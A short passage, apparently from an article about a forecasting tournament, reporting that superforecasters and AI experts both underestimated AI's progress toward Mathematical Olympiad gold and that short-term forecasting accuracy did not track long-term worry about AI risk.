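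By 2025 some of the tournament's short-term questions had answers, and both groups had underestimated AI's progress. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given it 8.6%. It reached that standard in July 2025. These errors are a reason to distrust both groups' timing, and perhaps to think that their estimates of AI risk were too low. But the institute found no clear link between how accurate people were on the short-term questions and how worried they were about the long term, so we can't yet tell from their records which side to believe.
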